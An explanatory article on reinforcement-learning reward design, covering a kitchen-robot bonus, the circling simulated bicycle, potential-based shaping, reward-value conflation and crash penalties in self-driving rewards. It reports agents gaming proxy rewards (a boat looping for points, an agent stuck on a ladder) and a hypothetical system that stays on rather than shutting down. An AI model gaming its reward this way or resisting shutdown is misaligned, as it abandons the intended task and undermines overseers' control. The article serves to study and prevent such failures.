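# Reward-based design of robot behaviour, and why adding a reward for a desired action can distort an agent's other goals

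## How reward points set a robot's priorities

In reward-based design, an engineer assigns points to outcomes, such as a clean plate or a collision, instead of specifying each movement a machine should make. A computer then searches for behaviour that earns many points, usually through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its score by trial and error. This suits robots because nobody can write down the right motor command for every position of a cup, but it is often easy to tell afterwards whether the cup reached the table.

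An obvious way to fix a robot's unsafe behaviour is to add points for the safe action or subtract them for the unsafe one. These points go into the same total as the existing ones, so they can also change how much the robot does of everything else. The effect is mostly arithmetic, as a kitchen example can show.

### Agent, reward and return

The *agent* is the part of the robot that chooses what to do. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. In a kitchen, the state might include the position of the robot's arm, the number of dirty plates and whether a cupboard door is open. Reaching for a plate would be an action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In modern robots it is usually a neural network.

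What training or planning tries to make large is not the next reward but the *return*: the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards usually counting for less. In symbols,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the quantity of interest is the expected return, the average over the ways things might turn out. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

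Changing the discount factor γ alone can reverse a robot's choice. If a robot can have either 4 points now or 10 points ten steps later, the optimal policy depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 3.5 points now, so the optimal policy is to take the 4 points. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 9, so the optimal policy is to wait. The discount factor also determines the value of a recurring reward. One point at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a small reward that never ends can outweigh a large one received once.

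We can't judge how much plates matter to a robot just from knowing that it earns ten points for each one. Their importance also depends on what else earns points, how often it does so, how long each reward takes to earn, and how far in the future that reward comes.

### The plates and the cupboard door

A hypothetical household robot earns 10 points for each plate it washes. Each plate takes two minutes, so washing earns 5 points a minute. The robot works for an hour and has more dirty plates than it can finish. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and a partly washed plate earns a proportional share of its points. An hour of washing therefore earns 300 points.

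The owner keeps finding a cupboard door open and adds a reward of 3 points for closing it. The robot can open the door and close it again in 15 seconds, which earns 12 points a minute. Washing a plate takes two minutes and earns 10 points, while the door would earn 24 in the same time. The optimal policy is therefore to keep opening and closing the door and leave the plates, even though closing the door once earns less than washing a plate.

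The points the agent receives are a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the owner wants. *Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward without achieving what the designers wanted, and the cupboard is a very small example. The owner compared 3 points with 10, but the agent's behaviour depends on points per minute, which are 12 against 5.

A smaller bonus helps, as long as it isn't too small. Fifteen seconds of washing earns 1.25 points, so a bonus of exactly 1.25 makes opening and closing the door as rewarding as washing plates. This is the *indifference point*, the rate at which a reward function (the rule that assigns the points) ranks two options equally. At 1 point per closing, repeatedly opening and closing the door earns 4 points a minute, less than the 5 from washing. If closing alone takes 5 seconds, the robot will still close a door it finds open, since it gives up about 0.42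 points of washing to gain 1. Any bonus between 0.42 and 1.25 therefore produces roughly what the owner had in mind.

That range depends on how quickly the robot earns points by washing. Suppose the evening's pans take four minutes each and still earn 10 points. Washing then earns 2.5 points a minute, and the bonus at which the robot is indifferent between washing and the cupboard falls to 0.625 points. The 1-point bonus that worked at lunch now keeps it at the cupboard all evening. Once the sink is empty, even the smallest bonus earns the robot more than standing still.

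The owner could instead give the 3 points only once per shift, so that the robot gains nothing by closing the door again. The state must then record whether the bonus is still available, because otherwise no policy can depend on it. But if the door is shut when the shift begins, the robot loses 1.25 points of washing by opening and closing it and gains 3, so the optimal policy is to open the cupboard in order to close it. And if someone leaves the door open after the robot has received the bonus, the robot has no reason to close it.

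A third repair is a *penalty*, which subtracts points when the robot opens the door. While there are plates to wash, any penalty above 1.75 sends the robot back to them, because opening and closing the door then earns less than 1.25 points. A penalty of 3 cancels the bonus, so opening and closing the door earns nothing, but the robot still earns 3 points for shutting a door that someone else left open. Pairing the bonus with an equal penalty is a simple relative of potential-based shaping, a technique for adding rewards safely that developed through work on problems like that of the circling bicycle.

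A larger penalty also causes problems. Suppose the owner also wants plates put away in the cupboard, at 10 points each, and sets the penalty for opening the door at 20 to be safe. Opening the door, putting one plate away and closing the door then earns 10 + 3 − 20 = −7 points, so the robot leaves clean plates on the counter until there are enough to make the total for a trip positive.

It would be more direct to score the state of the door than the act of closing it, for example by deducting 1 point for every minute it stands open. The robot could then no longer earn points by reopening the door and closing it again, and closing it early in the shift would save many points. The designer would still have to choose the size of the deduction, because it affects how the robot prioritises the door against the plates.

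### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Some changes to a reward don't affect which policy is best. If the owner gives 1,000 points per plate and 300 per closing, instead of 10 and 3, every policy's return grows a hundredfold and their order stays the same. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves, for tasks without an end, that two reward functions rank any pair of behaviours the same way if the expected returns of one are a positive linear transformation of the other's. The multiplier has to be positive, since multiplying by −1 makes the worst policy the best. It also has to apply to every reward. Engineers often write a reward as a sum of *reward terms*, each multiplied by a *weight*. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but doubling only one makes its term count twice as much relative to the others.

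Like scaling, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank in a task that never ends, because a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. An appendix to *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) derives both results from the standard equation for the value of an action. The derivation for shifting depends on every policy collecting the constant for the same length of time, a condition that fails when the agent can end the episode.

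Suppose the robot has five plates to wash and no time limit. The episode ends when it rolls onto its charging dock, which earns 5 points, and the trip to the dock takes no time. The robot scores highest by washing all five plates and then docking, for 55 points. The table shows what happens when the owner adds a constant to the reward for every minute of the episode.

| Added per minute | Wash five plates, then dock | Dock at once | Optimal policy |
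|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 5 | Wash, then dock at any time |
| −1 | 45 | 5 | Wash, then dock promptly |
| −6 | −5 | 5 | Dock at once and leave the plates |
| +1 | 65 | 5 | Wash, then put off docking for ever |

A small time penalty is a common way to make a robot work faster. A penalty of 1 point per minute works for a robot that earns 10 points per plate and spends two minutes on each. At 6 points per minute, the robot loses 12 points for every 10 it earns, so it scores higher by stopping. The break-even penalty is 5 points per minute, the rate at which plates earn points. If the robot instead gains 1 point per minute, it finishes the plates and then stays in the kitchen, because each further minute adds a point and it can always collect the 5 points for docking later.

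According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only potential-based shaping, apart from rescaling and shifting rewards, is sure to preserve the best policy in every environment, and it too needs an extra condition when episodes end. Even when the best policy is preserved, a learning program may find it less easily. In practice, a large constant offset can make standard methods learn much worse.

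### Paying people for one task among several

Employers have long had a version of the cupboard problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and good writing and instead drill the basic skills on the test. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave test answers to students in her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

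In the model, the worker divides attention among tasks. In its central version, the burden of working depends only on the total amount of attention, and each further hour is harder than the last, so giving more attention to one task makes it harder to attend to every other task. The employer sees noisy measures of some of the work and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, and the employer does not mind it. Unlike most earlier models of this kind, this one also assumes that people do some work without any incentive pay, up to a limit, because they do not find all work unpleasant.

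In their first proposition, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-improvement contractor who divides effort between two activities. One, such as courtesy and attention to detail, cannot be measured, but the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without it. The other, such as finishing on time, can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. With any bonus, hurrying earns more than care for the same effort, so the contractor only hurries and the job becomes worthless. With a flat fee, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and does not mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division.

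This is close to what happened to the plates, but an added reward doesn't always do harm. When doing more of either of two tasks makes the other easier, the same model implies that the measured task should have a stronger reward. A bonus for clearing the table might help the washing-up in this way, since clearing brings plates to the sink.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing what the worker gives up to do it. The employer can reduce what the worker gives up by weakening the incentives for competing activities or by forbidding them. In their model, it is better to forbid more activities when performance is hard to measure. The kitchen equivalent is a latch that the robot cannot work, or a rule in its control program that rejects any command to open the cupboard. Such a rule is a *constraint*, a limit that the policy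 must stay within. It is set separately from the reward, so no number of points can outweigh it.

The economists' remedy of a flat fee does not work for a robot. A contractor on a flat fee still does some work, out of habits and preferences that the contract did not create, but a robot whose reward is the same whatever it does has no such motives. In an unending task, every policy then earns the same return, so the robot has no reason to wash a plate rather than stand idle. Its owner therefore has to make the reward depend on what the robot does.

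The robot's tasks also compete for a different reason than those in the model, where attention is tiring. The robot does not tire, but it has only one pair of arms and sixty minutes. If it could close the door with a spare arm while washing, and could not open it again, the bonus would not reduce the number of plates it washed.

### Planning with a reward and being shaped by one

Only some robots work out these sums themselves. A planning agent does so using a model of the kitchen and a copy of the reward function. It predicts what each sequence of actions would earn and carries out the highest-scoring one it finds. If the designer adds 3 points for closing the door, such a robot can walk to the cupboard on its next run without having tried the trick before.

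Many robots instead learn a policy, which maps states to actions, through training. A program lets the robot act, records the rewards and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Once trained, the robot may never use the reward function again. If the owner adds the cupboard bonus after training has finished, the robot's behaviour doesn't change. If training continues, the robot has to open and close the door by chance before the 3 points can make it more likely to do so again. If the owner later deletes the bonus, the robot may keep opening and closing the door until further training removes the habit.

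In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not automatically become the thing the agent pursues. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later learns that the button causes this strengthening, it still has no trained tendency to press the button, because it has never been rewarded for planning to do so.

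The essay states some limits of its argument, which Turner restricts to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards. The essay contrasts these with value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and passes high values back, step by step, to the states that lead there. If value iteration runs for long enough, it produces an optimal policy however distant the reward is, so a robot that used it would find the cupboard.

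Critics of the essay reply that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, and that an agent that understands the world well might earn most by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded. Turner answers that training selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as rubbish reaching the bin. This answer is weaker where reward and rubbish reaching the bin don't occur together, as at the cupboard door. Whether trained models do come to seek reward is a question for experiments, and the most informative ones are on language models.

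For this kind of policy, nothing in the robot represents points, so the sums in the kitchen example describe a pressure from training rather than a calculation the robot makes. The door earns 12 points a minute and the plates earn 5, so once the robot has happened on the door during training, further training will tend to favour it over the plates.

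## A bicycle rewarded for progress that rode in circles

An early and much-cited case of a bonus displacing the task it was meant to help comes from a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal. They also rewarded it for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop that earned this reward repeatedly.

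A *shaping reward* is an extra reward meant to guide learning, added to the reward that measures the real aim. The word "shaping" comes from psychology. To train a rat to push a lever, B. F. Skinner rewarded every movement towards the lever, because the rat might take a very long time to push it by chance.

### The simulated bicycle

The balancing half of the task needed no shaping. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes this half in the Danish magazine *Kvant*. At each time step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified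 the equations but made the bicycle harder to ride.

The agent learned only from punishment for falling. In the first 151 attempts of one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. Averaged over 40 agents, learning took about 500 falls. Training stopped when an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds, in which time the bicycle covered 2.8 kilometres. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the same task with a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, nine possible actions and a discount factor of 0.99.

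Riding to a particular place is harder to learn in this way. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres away, or about six minutes at that speed. A beginner that wobbles about at random will almost never get there to receive a reward. The reward would also come very late. Even if the agent made only one decision a second, a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the reward's value at the start to less than 3% of its full size. A beginner can earn a reward for each bit of progress, and that reward arrives at once.

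But the bicycle can also earn the reward for progress without ever reaching the goal. A perfect circle around the goal would earn nothing, since the bicycle's distance from the goal would never change. On any other loop, the bicycle gets closer during one part of the lap and moves away during another. If it gains more reward while getting closer than it loses while moving away, its total reward grows with every lap.

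The reward for balancing gave the agent no reason to prefer a circle to the road to the goal. It gave the agent a reason not to fall, and riding in a steady circle is one way to stay up, but staying upright earned 0 points per step wherever the bicycle went. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, attribute the circling to the reward for progress, and they reproduced the problem in a task that involved no balancing.

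Their agent started in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid and received a reward for reaching the bottom right corner. They added 1 point for every move right or down, since those moves lead towards the goal, and nothing for moves left or up. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a loop of moves that kept earning the bonus. An agent with no bonus learned to reach the goal, and one that received the same advice in a different form, described below, learned faster still.

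Later algorithms have learned to steer a simulated bicycle without a shaping reward, but engineers still combine several rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train a controller for a real bicycle, with a reward that combined terms for balance, speed and steering.

### Why going back and forth earned more

A simplified version of the bicycle task shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, and reaching it earns 10 points and ends the episode. Each step toward the goal earns 1 point, each step away from it carries no penalty, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

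An agent that rides straight to the goal earns 1 point on each of ten steps and another 10 on the last:

(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) + 10γ⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7

An agent that takes one step forward and one step back, for ever, earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The agent can do slightly better by riding to within one step of the goal and going back and forth there, for a return of about 54.1. That is the optimal policy under this reward, so a well-trained agent would never reach the goal.

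The obvious correction is to make the goal worth more. An agent one step away can finish for 1 point plus the value of the goal, or keep turning back for a return of about 49.7. Finishing is therefore better only if the goal is worth more than about 48.7 points. This threshold depends heavily on the discount factor, rising from 48.7 at γ = 0.99 to nearly 500 at γ = 0.999. Alternatively, the designer could keep the goal at 10 points and reduce the bonus to below about 0.2 points per step at γ = 0.99, or below about 0.02 at γ = 0.999.

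Subtracting 1 point for every step away from the goal works better, because it cancels the point the agent earned for a step toward it. Going back and forth then earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, for a return of about 0.5.

### A bonus that cancels itself

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher in states that seem more promising. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an additional reward

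F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem that adding the extra reward does not change the task's optimal policy, for any potential whose values stay within some limit.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second reward counts for γ times as much, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with the next, and so on down the line. After n steps, all that remains is

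γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. They change every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the cancellation happens in every possible run and therefore in the average.

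For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 points, and stepping back loses 0.9. Since Φ(s₀) = −10, the shaping rewards add 10 points to every policy's return.

| Policy | Goal reward only | With 1 point per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
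| Ride to the goal | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Back and forth at the start | 0 | 50.3 | 10.0 |
| Back and forth one step from the goal | 0 | 54.1 | 10.0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Riding to the goal beats every alternative by 9.1 points, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

If an episode ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) may not have shrunk to zero, so the potential of every final state has to be zero. This condition explains why the kitchen robot put off docking when it earned a point for every extra minute. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) everywhere. To set the potential to zero at the dock, the owner would have to give the robot c/(1 − γ) on arrival. With 1 point a minute and a discount factor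 of 0.99 per minute, that is 100 points, which equals the discounted value of a point a minute for ever, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, a qualification that Harutyunyan and colleagues state in a footnote. Any other shaping reward that depends on the transition changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and original reward, but it may be harmless in the environment at hand. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for each step closer to the goal isn't potential-based. The bicycle still does best by riding to the goal if reaching it is worth 10 points, but the same bonus would keep it going back and forth if the goal were worth 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's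 optimal policies, for designers who do know their environment.

### What such a bonus cannot do

The theorem was good news for engineers who wanted faster learning, but it is awkward for someone who wants to use such a bonus to make a robot safer. Because the bonus cannot change which policy is best, it cannot install a behaviour that the original reward didn't favour.

In the cupboard door example, without discounting, the owner could give the closed door a potential of 3 and the open door a potential of 0. If somebody leaves the door open before the shift and the robot closes it, the robot earns 3 points and then loses them when the shift ends, because the final potential must be zero. The robot has given up some washing for no net reward from the door, so the optimal policy is to leave it open. The earlier scheme, with a bonus and an equal penalty, did get the door closed, but only because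 it wasn't fully potential-based and let the robot keep its 3 points at the end of the shift.

The same holds for a bicycle that takes a short cut through a playground. The short cut takes ten steps and the road around it takes twelve, so with a goal worth 10 points the two routes return 9.13 and 8.95. If a designer gave the playground a very low potential, the bicycle would lose many points on the way in and, allowing for the discount, get them all back on the way out, so the short cut would still be ahead by 0.18. A real penalty for entering the playground would change the route if it were large enough. If the bicycle enters on its fifth step, the penalty has to be more than about 0.19 points. The designer then has to choose how heavily to penalise riding through a playground, and consider what happens when the goal is worth more or the detour is longer.

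Potential-based shaping might make a trained robot safer in practice, since training often stops well before it reaches an optimal policy, but it is a weak safeguard. Many learning methods keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are shifted by the potential. The shaping therefore acts as a starting guess about which states are good. If the guess favours a cautious route and the original reward favours a risky one, more training tends to correct the guess.

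### Practical limits

Shaping can also fail at its intended job of speeding up learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, setting the potential of each state to its true optimal value, which is the return the best policy would earn from there. No potential could guide the agent better, because every optimal action gets a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action gets less. Yet when all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took longer to become stable.

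This happens because the agent compares rewards with its current estimates. If the estimates start too high, every action earns less than expected, and the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start too low, the first mediocre action earns more than expected, and the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential can correct for this, except at the final states, where the potential must stay at zero. In tasks with short episodes, or with several possible endings of which only one is good, the correction can therefore push the agent towards the wrong ending or away from all of them.

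Müller and Kudenko also describe a problem that comes from discounting. When potentials are positive, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a potential of 50, the agent has to improve by more than about 0.5 to earn anything. When potentials are negative, small steps in the wrong direction can earn points. In the bicycle example, standing still ten steps from the goal earned 0.1 points per time step, and drifting backwards by less than a tenth of a step would also earn a small reward. These rewards cancel in the end, but they can mislead an agent early in training. Müller and Kudenko conclude that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish there has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

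It is also hard to choose a potential that has the intended effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state. Using a version of the method in which actions also have potentials, the expert gives that action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. When the agent takes the action, it moves from a potential of 1 to a potential of 0 and so receives −1, which discourages the action the expert wanted to encourage. The method Harutyunyan and colleagues propose avoids this by having a second learning process work out a changing potential from the expert's advice, and this was the form of advice that sped up learning on the grid.

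They also tried plain bonuses on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The bonus rewarded pushes towards the side the pole was leaning towards. The agent that received the bonus directly did much less badly than on the grid, so ignoring the theorem doesn't always do serious harm.

Adamczyk and colleagues use the agent's current estimate of how good each state is, multiplied by a constant, as the potential, so they don't have to choose one themselves. They prove that learning converges if the constant is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99. In tests on 40 Atari games, a constant of about 2 worked best, so the improvement came from settings the proof doesn't cover.

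*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares direct and potential-based rewards on a humanoid robot, explains that a direct reward is based on the robot's current state, whereas a potential-based one rewards improvement. A robot given a direct reward for an upright posture keeps earning points while it stays upright. With a potential-based reward, it earns points for straightening up and loses them for slumping. The paper also notes earlier work in which a two-legged robot learned faster with potential-based rewards, though the gain depended strongly on the quality of the reference movements from which the researchers built the potential. Designers of self-driving cars and walking robots face the same choice when they add a reward for good driving or a steady gait.

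### How much harm a small error can do

The bicycle's bonus was large compared with the goal, but even a small mistake in a reward can do substantial harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They study rewards that give some credit for a means to an end, as the bicycle's reward for progress did.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as the working day of a courier bicycle. In the first state, the courier waits for an order and earns 0 points per step. In the second, it stands at a customer's door and loses 1 point per step. In the third, it hands over the parcel, earns M points, and then goes back to waiting. At each step, the courier chooses to move or stay. Moving while waiting takes it to a customer's door with a small probability ε, and moving from the door always leads to the delivery.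 They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. If the courier always moves, it spends an average of 15 steps waiting, one step at the door, and one step delivering. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the highest possible rate. The worst policy is to go to the door and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

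Now suppose the designer likes to see the courier at the door and changes the reward for standing there from −1 to a positive number d. Staying at the door earns d per step, while a full round of waiting, door and delivery earns 20 + d in 17 steps. Staying is better when d is larger than (20 + d)/17, which means larger than 1.25. Above this threshold, a courier that optimises the reward will stand at the door for ever, even when a delivery is worth almost 16 times as much as a step there. If orders are rarer and ε is 1/100, a round takes 102 steps on average and the threshold falls to about 0.2.

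Marklund and colleagues measure the error more generally. The *value* of a state measures how good it is to be there, counting the rewards that will follow under the best policy. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, being at the door has a value 16.8 points higher than waiting, and handing over the parcel 18.9 points higher. The door is almost as good as the delivery in value, even though it has the lowest reward of the three states. They say that a proxy reward *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from rescaling and shifting, it equals 1 − β times the true reward plus β times the value.

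In this case, a mixture with 10% value does no harm. The door has a reward of about 0.8 and a full round earns 1.2 per step, so the courier keeps delivering. With 15% value, the door has a reward of about 1.7 and a round earns less than 1.3 per step, so the courier stays at the door. Its true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1. The damage is sudden because the optimal policy stays the same over a range of proxy rewards and then switches to a completely different one.

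The share of value at which the switch happens depends on the environment:

| Reward for a delivery (M) | Chance of an order per step (ε) | Best true average | Share of value that causes the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 1/100 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.97 | 2.0% |

The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it approaches zero as deliveries become more valuable and orders rarer. This is essentially their first theorem. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, M can be made large enough and ε small enough that every policy optimal for the proxy earns a true average of −1, the lowest possible, whenever conflation is above that minimum. The theorem shows that no error of this kind is small enough to be safe in all environments, although a small error can be harmless in a given environment, as in the 10% example.

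The same value function would be harmless if it were used as a potential. The courier would earn points for arriving at the door and nothing for staying there, and the gains and losses over a full round would add up to zero. Rewarding an agent repeatedly for being in a promising state is a mistake, because only reaching that state is progress.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to the mistake. The environment must have high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states with a reward well below average that it can. The bicycle's task came close to this pattern, since the bicycle could reach the goal only once but could ride back and forth near it indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation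 to be too strict for real rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Their evidence from more complicated environments consists mostly of examples. One comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using rewards learned from human judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. People comparing two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, and a standard method for learning rewards treats that preference as a reward for the position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, this method can learn the value function instead of the reward.

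A designer who saw the courier standing at the door would presumably change the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept this point about one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist that keeps its patients practising short exercises and never cures them, but they reply that once the provider has fixed one such problem, the system may find another intermediate step to repeat. They also apply the idea to shutdown. If people want a system to switch itself off and reward each step towards doing so, the system may earn most by staying on and repeating the steps.

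In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game, which went in circles for the same reason as the bicycle. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a place where it could turn in a circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. A potential based on the boat's position along the course would have made circling worthless, but it would have added the same total to every other way of driving too, so the designers would still have had to reward finishing to get the boat to finish.

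## Self-driving cars and the price put on a crash

When engineers train a self-driving car by reinforcement learning, they usually give it points for making progress and subtract points for crashing. The size of the crash penalty relative to the rest of the reward determines how much risk the car should take to get somewhere. A designer can easily pick a number without working out how much risk it allows. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) calculated the risk allowed by published designs. Most of the designs they could test gave more points for a trip that ends in a crash than for leaving the car parked.

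They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the resulting 19 papers for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

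### Eight checks

The review proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward favour a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
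| 2. Preference order | Do people agree with the reward about which of two trips is better? | 7 of 9 designs preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | How much risk does the reward accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| 4. Loopholes | Has the trained car picked up a bad habit that earns points? | No catastrophic cases; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
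| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | All 10 designs did |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the car learned well? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the task's definition? | 9 of 10 papers did |

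The 13 papers with shaping rewards included eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight separated its shaping rewards from the reward for the real aim, or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

For the second check, they compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking place. They could not estimate returns for one of the ten designs, because collisions seem to be impossible in its task.

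The reward published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, is an extreme case. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a crash that does the greatest possible damage. That penalty cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre route, the car would earn 501 points if it crashed halfway, 1,003 if it completed the trip and 0 if it stayed parked. A crash lowers the car's total mainly because it ends the episode, so the car can't earn points for the other 500 metres.

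### How to find the indifference point

A reward function can score a guaranteed crash below staying parked and still give driving a higher expected return when the risk of a crash is far too high. To check for this, the designer calculates the returns for completing the trip, crashing, and staying parked. Driving leads to one of the first two outcomes, and the indifference point is the crash probability at which its expected return equals that of staying parked.

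Suppose a completed trip is worth 100 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the chance of a crash is q, the expected return from driving is

100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q

The expected return is above zero whenever q is below 2/3. The reward passes the second check, since a certain crash is worse than staying parked, but driving has a higher expected return than staying parked even if 60% of trips end in a crash. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 10,000, the expected return becomes 100 − 10,100q and the limit on q falls to about 1%.

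The same sum gives the number of completed trips that the reward demands for each crash:

(return parked − return of a crash) / (return of a completed trip − return parked)

In the example, this is 0.5 with the smaller penalty and 100 with the larger one. The formula uses all three returns, so the crash penalty alone doesn't determine how much caution a reward encourages.

The review includes a reward design by Isele and colleagues (2018) for crossing road junctions. The car gets 1 point for crossing, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that the episode ends after 20 seconds. A completed crossing then scores 0.8, staying put scores −1 and crashing halfway scores −10.1. The formula gives 9.1/1.8, or about 5.1 completed crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing before the crash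 and multiplying by 20 metres gives 0.11 km per collision. If the car can drive further than that between crashes, the reward favours driving over staying put.

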